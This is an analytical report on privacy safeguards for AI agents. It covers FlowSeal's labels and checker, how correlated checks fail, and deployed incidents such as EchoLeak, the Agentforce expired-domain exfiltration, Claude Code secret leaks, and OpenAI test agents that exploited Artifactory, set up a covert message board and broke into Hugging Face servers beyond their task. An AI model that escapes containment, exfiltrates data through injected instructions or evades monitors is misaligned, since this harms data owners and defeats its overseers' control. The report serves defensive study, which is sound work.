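The customer can influence the checker only through what the assistant writes in the draft. Under its instructions, the checker must block anything derivable from a protected record, whether or not it would do harm. The public delivery terms would therefore pass, which avoids one of the main problems with label creep. But if the company registered the whole note as one record, the checker should block the colleague's name too. To release the name, the company would have to register the surgery, the return date and the reduced pay as separate records and leave the name out.

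FlowSeal allows text *c* to go to destination *d* if:

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

Here ℓ gives the label, and ⊑ means "is no stricter than". Shim and colleagues prove that under this rule, protected information can reach an unauthorised outsider only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE. Under the conservative rule, anything the agent writes after reading a protected record gets a label too strict to meet the first condition, so only the checker can release it.

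The theorem assumes that every outgoing call passes through the interceptor and that every sensitive record has a label. In one test, FlowSeal let through a health detail that nobody had registered. The theorem also doesn't show that the checker is accurate, which only experiments can do.

### Tests against manipulation

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against three new kinds of manipulation, none of which uses prompt injection. One presents disclosure as shared work. Another gets the agent to reveal which facts are true through what it leaves unchanged. The third separates the request from the place where the agent discloses the information. They ran 105 scenarios three times each, and compared FlowSeal with five other defences, including these three:

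| Defence | Items leaked: shared work | Items leaked: facts left unchanged | Items leaked: separate channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent instructions in the agent's prompt | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Stricter instructions with a fixed sequence of steps | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Output-only firewall | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

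The firewall uses a language model to judge outgoing messages but doesn't track which records the agent used. It leaked more than half the protected items and prevented most of the useful work. However, the researchers turned off the part that limits what the agent receives, so the result doesn't show how well the complete firewall works.

They then changed parts of FlowSeal and repeated the shared-work test:

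| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker that always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| No guidance in the agent's prompt | 8.8% | 74.4% |

This is the best evidence for combining the two safeguards. Without the interceptor, protection depended on the agent following its instructions, and more than a quarter of the items leaked. Almost as many leaked with a checker that always allowed messages. A checker that always blocked them made the agent useless, partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for permission. Its measured leak rate was still 1.3%, higher than the complete system's, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

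Shim and colleagues also ran a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, using the attack based on unchanged facts. PrivacyChecker, the Microsoft tool that lists information flows and judges each one, leaked 34.7% of the items, while FlowSeal leaked none. The attacker's page described the disclosure as coordination of medical treatment, and PrivacyChecker accepted this. In this test, its verdict was also only advice, so the agent could ignore it. The test counted only facts the agent copied word for word, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

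### Paraphrases, permission and repeated attempts

Paraphrase is still the checker's main weakness. Shim and colleagues report that the checker can miss a sensitive fact when it is reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. It can also block a harmless message that only mentions a protected record by name. Like other filters that check each message separately, it may also miss a fact that an attacker splits across several messages.

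FlowSeal also prevents many disclosures that should happen. In another test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask for protected information, and the information's owner agreed to share it whenever the agent asked. Agents using FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. The researchers attribute this to agents asking for permission less often. That probably isn't the only cause, because agents asked 23% to 30% less often than with the other defences, but made 46% to 62% fewer successful disclosures. The 72.4% figure for harmless tasks doesn't reflect these missed disclosures, because those tasks required no protected information.

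The attacks also weren't designed to defeat FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues developed them against defences that rely on the agent's prompt, and an attacker who knew about the checker might concentrate on wording that it misses. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not among the strongest models of 2026. Stronger models might help the checker catch more paraphrases, but might also help an attacker find ones it misses.

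The tests excluded prompt injection, so they don't measure how often an injected instruction could make the agent add text to the draft telling the checker to return SAFE.

Repeated attempts are another risk, because the agent can rewrite a blocked message and try again. It can also submit a draft to the same checker before sending it. In one run, the checker approved a vague draft when the agent asked in advance, then blocked the agent's attempt to publish it. The later check prevented a leak, but the two answers suggest that the checker isn't consistent. If a checker had a 10% chance of missing a leak each time, and its errors were random, the chance of at least one miss in five attempts would be:

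1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A limit on rewrites would reduce this risk, although it would also stop some agents from fixing an honest mistake.

### When two checks miss less than one

People often justify layers of protection with simple arithmetic. If two checks each miss 10% of leaks, and either one can block a message, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is correct only if their errors are independent. If each check misses a share *p* of leaks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

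share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 10%, the checks together miss 1% of leaks when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, where the extra check catches no additional leaks.

Checks that share a weakness tend to miss the same leaks. Two copies of a model are likely to overlook many of the same paraphrases. Two different models would both miss a secret left off the list of protected records they share. An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for wording that gets past both checks and reusing it.

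The results of Anthropic's test can be used to measure this overlap, because the human testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier and the testers missed 110 of the same commands, about 10 more than expected if their errors had been independent. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. Adding a tester's refusals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

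Engineers can make checks less likely to fail together by giving each one different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a separate classifier that evaluates the agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Instructions in a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, even if they mislead the agent.

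The drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where a value came from, which often determines whether a message is a leak. FlowSeal also hides the conversation from its checker but supplies the protected records. When Anthropic gave its classifier extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

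The way a company combines the checks matters as much as their independence. Suppose each check misses 10% of leaks and wrongly stops 3% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for blocking a message | Leaks missed | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block it | 1% | 5.9% |
| Both checks must object | 19% | 0.09% |

Anthropic's classifier uses the stricter requirement for blocking. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reviews only those. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

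FlowSeal also releases a message if either the labels permit it or the checker approves it. If the company mistakenly listed the customer as an authorised reader of the note, the email would go out without the checker comparing it with the note. If the labels were right, a single mistake by the checker would be enough to cause a leak. The 1% calculation therefore doesn't apply to FlowSeal's labels and checker.

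The pump company could get closer to it by also limiting what the assistant reads. If the staff folder were set to return only the covering colleague's name, news of the surgery could leak only if the folder returned too much and the checker then missed it in the draft. A mistake in the folder's permissions has little to do with how the assistant words an apology, so the two errors should be much closer to independent.

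## How each safeguard has failed in deployed agents

In the laboratory, researchers test safeguards against attacks they have chosen in advance. In deployed agents, safeguards have also failed for more ordinary reasons. Microsoft's software skipped two mail folders when it applied a rule, and Salesforce kept trusting a web domain whose registration had lapsed.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

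Microsoft's Copilot can read a user's mailbox and documents, except those an administrator has excluded with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule based on labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working. The author sent a message about an invented Project Bunny, labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot found the email but declined to disclose its contents.

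On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot was using emails whose labels should have blocked it. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

The labels and the rule were correct, but the software didn't apply the rule in two folders. This was a failure of complete mediation, the requirement to check every access. Both folders are widely used, and confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that checking Sent Items looks like an easy test to run before release.

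Microsoft said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The user had written the emails Copilot summarized. Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The claim about access controls is plausible, since the ordinary mailbox permissions seem to have held. The claim about data protection policies is harder to accept, because one of those policies failed. Microsoft may have meant that customers' settings hadn't changed.

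If Microsoft is right, the bug did little direct harm, because a user who reads a summary of her own email learns nothing new. The danger is that Copilot could include confidential information in text meant for someone else. Suppose a personnel manager at the pump company had sent a colleague an email labeled Confidential about the account manager's operation, and then asked Copilot to draft an update for a customer. The bug could have put that email into Copilot's context, and the draft could then have mentioned the operation.

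An output filter with access to the recipient's address and the text of the labelled email might have caught that draft. It would have been little use on the summaries, because they went to someone who was allowed to read the emails.

### One email past three checks

EchoLeak was an earlier flaw in the same product. According to Reddy and Gujral, a stranger could extract data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the user doing anything. Copilot had access to the user's private Microsoft 365 data, and the stranger's email could enter the same context.

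Researchers at the security company Aim found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. An unauthorised attacker could have used it to obtain information over a network, according to Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously.

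Copilot had safeguards of both kinds, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions, and other software removed links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy listed the addresses from which a browser could load content for a page.

The links mattered because loading a web address can send out any data the agent has put in it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts about a dozen products where people had already found this general type of attack.

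None of the three checks used the most important fact, which was that a stranger's email had shaped an answer containing private data. A rule like FORGE's, which blocks outgoing messages that depend on both private data and untrusted content, wouldn't have needed to recognise the email as malicious or the link as suspicious. But it would have worked only if Microsoft had treated loading a link or image as an outgoing message, and it would also have blocked some harmless answers. Adding another classifier would have been easier, but the attackers had already found wording that one classifier missed.

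### An approved address that anyone could buy

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for running AI agents on a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a web form where potential customers leave their details. Noma, a security company, found that a stranger could put instructions for the agent in the form. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent followed the instructions, collected other people's details from the customer database and put them in the address of an image.

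Salesforce's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Willison (2025) reports that Noma's researchers registered it and received customer data in their server's logs. According to SecurityWeek, a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

Unlike Copilot's DLP rule, this rule was applied where it should have been. The browser found the image's domain on the list and loaded the image. But the list identified only the domain, while Salesforce meant to trust the domain's owner, which had been Salesforce itself. Once the registration lapsed, someone else could own the domain without any change to the rule, the agent or the checking software. A monitor could meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still let the data out in this way.

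Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the list. It also added a rule that stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The new rule closes a gap, but it relies on a list of trusted addresses that somebody still has to keep up to date.

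A filter that inspected image URLs as well as visible text would probably have caught Noma's demonstration, because the stolen data included email addresses, which have a fixed format that simple pattern matching can find. But an attacker who expected such a filter could have told the agent to encode the data first. Tighter permissions would have been more reliable, since the agent could read the details of other potential customers when the employee had asked about only one.

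### The agents that left OpenAI's test environment

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented failure of containment, although it began in an internal test rather than a product. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work (OpenAI, 2026). Containment therefore depended heavily on access control.

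The agents had no direct internet access, only access to Artifactory, a shared service that downloaded software packages for them. OpenAI's technical report describes one agent that tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory.

The block on direct connections worked, but Artifactory was also part of the boundary. It needed internet access, and anyone who controlled it could use that access. It was a general-purpose commercial product, not the small, provable component that Anderson had in mind. Agents had already gained administrator rights over it in June, so it wasn't tamper-proof either.

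Some of the trouble didn't require a flaw. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for fetching packages. The agents also used them to leave files for one another in Artifactory, which became a message board for sharing what they had found. Download-only credentials would have prevented this first message board, although agents later built another by a different route.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

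OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credentials from new runs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

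OpenAI believes a content check would have helped. Its software agent Codex has a mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

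These results are encouraging, but they come from replaying an attack whose outcome OpenAI already knew. The agents also had no reviewer to evade at the time, and might have behaved differently if they had. Even if a reviewer had flagged the attack, someone would have had to respond quickly, and no one responded quickly to the June alert.

Another of OpenAI's preliminary experiments tested instructions instead of a separate check. With Codex's production software and standing instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level with the simpler test instructions. Some attempts would still occur in a large enough number of runs, and containment would have to stop them.

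Content checks also failed by obstructing Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Its investigators wanted to use language models to analyse the record of the attack, which contained thousands of malicious commands. Commercial providers' safeguards, which Hugging Face says "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the record to an outside provider.

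OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Since the incident, OpenAI has added controls of both kinds. It now requires high-risk code to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, and has restricted or replaced the shared services that agents can reach. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning.

### Passwords leaked without an attacker

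Coding assistants have leaked secrets during ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports a case from November. During a routine code review, an assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the machine instead and leaked live passwords.

Under least privilege, the assistant could have read only the file it needed. It would have got an error when that file was missing, and the passwords would never have entered its context. An output filter might have recognised access keys with a standard format, but it might have missed ordinary passwords, which can be almost any string of characters.

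The permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can itself cause leaks. A developer who is tired of its permission requests can choose "don't ask again". InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) explains that the agent then saves the approved command, often word for word and including any password in it, to a file in the project folder. A developer who publishes the project can easily publish that file too.

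The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The total includes secrets in older versions of projects and in related files. Of 16 coding agents, only Claude Code saved full approved commands in a project file by default, according to the Ukrainian news report *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (InternetUA, 2026).

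The permission check worked as designed and ran only commands that the developer had approved. Nobody had treated the file that recorded those approvals as a way for data to leak. Anthropic's documentation advised developers to keep the file out of their published code, but the software didn't enforce this in each project. In 263 repositories, the agent or its associated automation had added the secrets.

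Filters didn't fully make up for this, since existing scanners missed 215 of the leaked secrets. The head of Claude Code's development has said the team is considering built-in secret scanning and changes to permissions. Scanning would catch some passwords that developers put into commands, but it would be safer to store approvals where developers can't publish them by accident, because that would also protect passwords that no scanner recognises.

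Agents can also leak information in forms that many filters don't read, such as images. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) reported that coding agents had posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. A filter that searches only text would let a picture of an invoice through, but a rule against uploading anything to a public repository would block it.

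### Failures that become public

These cases show that particular failures can happen, and the better accounts explain why, but we can't tell from them how often such failures happen. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* notes that Microsoft hasn't said how many customers the bug affected. The date of the first customer report is known, but Microsoft may have introduced the bug much earlier. Even the Office 365 for IT Pros writer, who covers these products for a living, hadn't noticed that the bug affected his own organisation until a reader mentioned it.

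The flaws that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers found EchoLeak and the Agentforce flaw by examining well-known products, and an agent that a small firm built for itself is unlikely to get the same attention. Access control failures may be over-represented too, because a company can often trace a broken rule to a specific mistake, which it can fix and announce. When a filter misses a paraphrase, the company usually doesn't find out, which is also why recall is hard to measure.

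Successful blocks rarely make the news. The Hugging Face intrusion is a partial exception because the company also recorded the agents' failed actions. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the few that succeeded were enough for the agents to get in. The share of actions that fail is therefore a poor measure of whether containment worked.

Large scans can measure how often settings files expose secrets, although the rate depends on where people look. Apiiro found real secrets in 1,122 of roughly 104,000 published copies of Claude Code's settings file, or about 1.1%. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, describes a scan of software packages in a public registry by another security company, Lakera, which found live credentials in 33 of 428 copies of the same kind of file, or about 7.7%.

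The number of leaks found also depends on who is counting. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, found 31,088 distinct secrets, about twelve times Apiiro's total. Of GitGuardian's secrets, 5,343 still worked when it found them. The scans covered only files that somebody had already published, so neither percentage is the chance that a developer who clicks "don't ask again" will leak a password.
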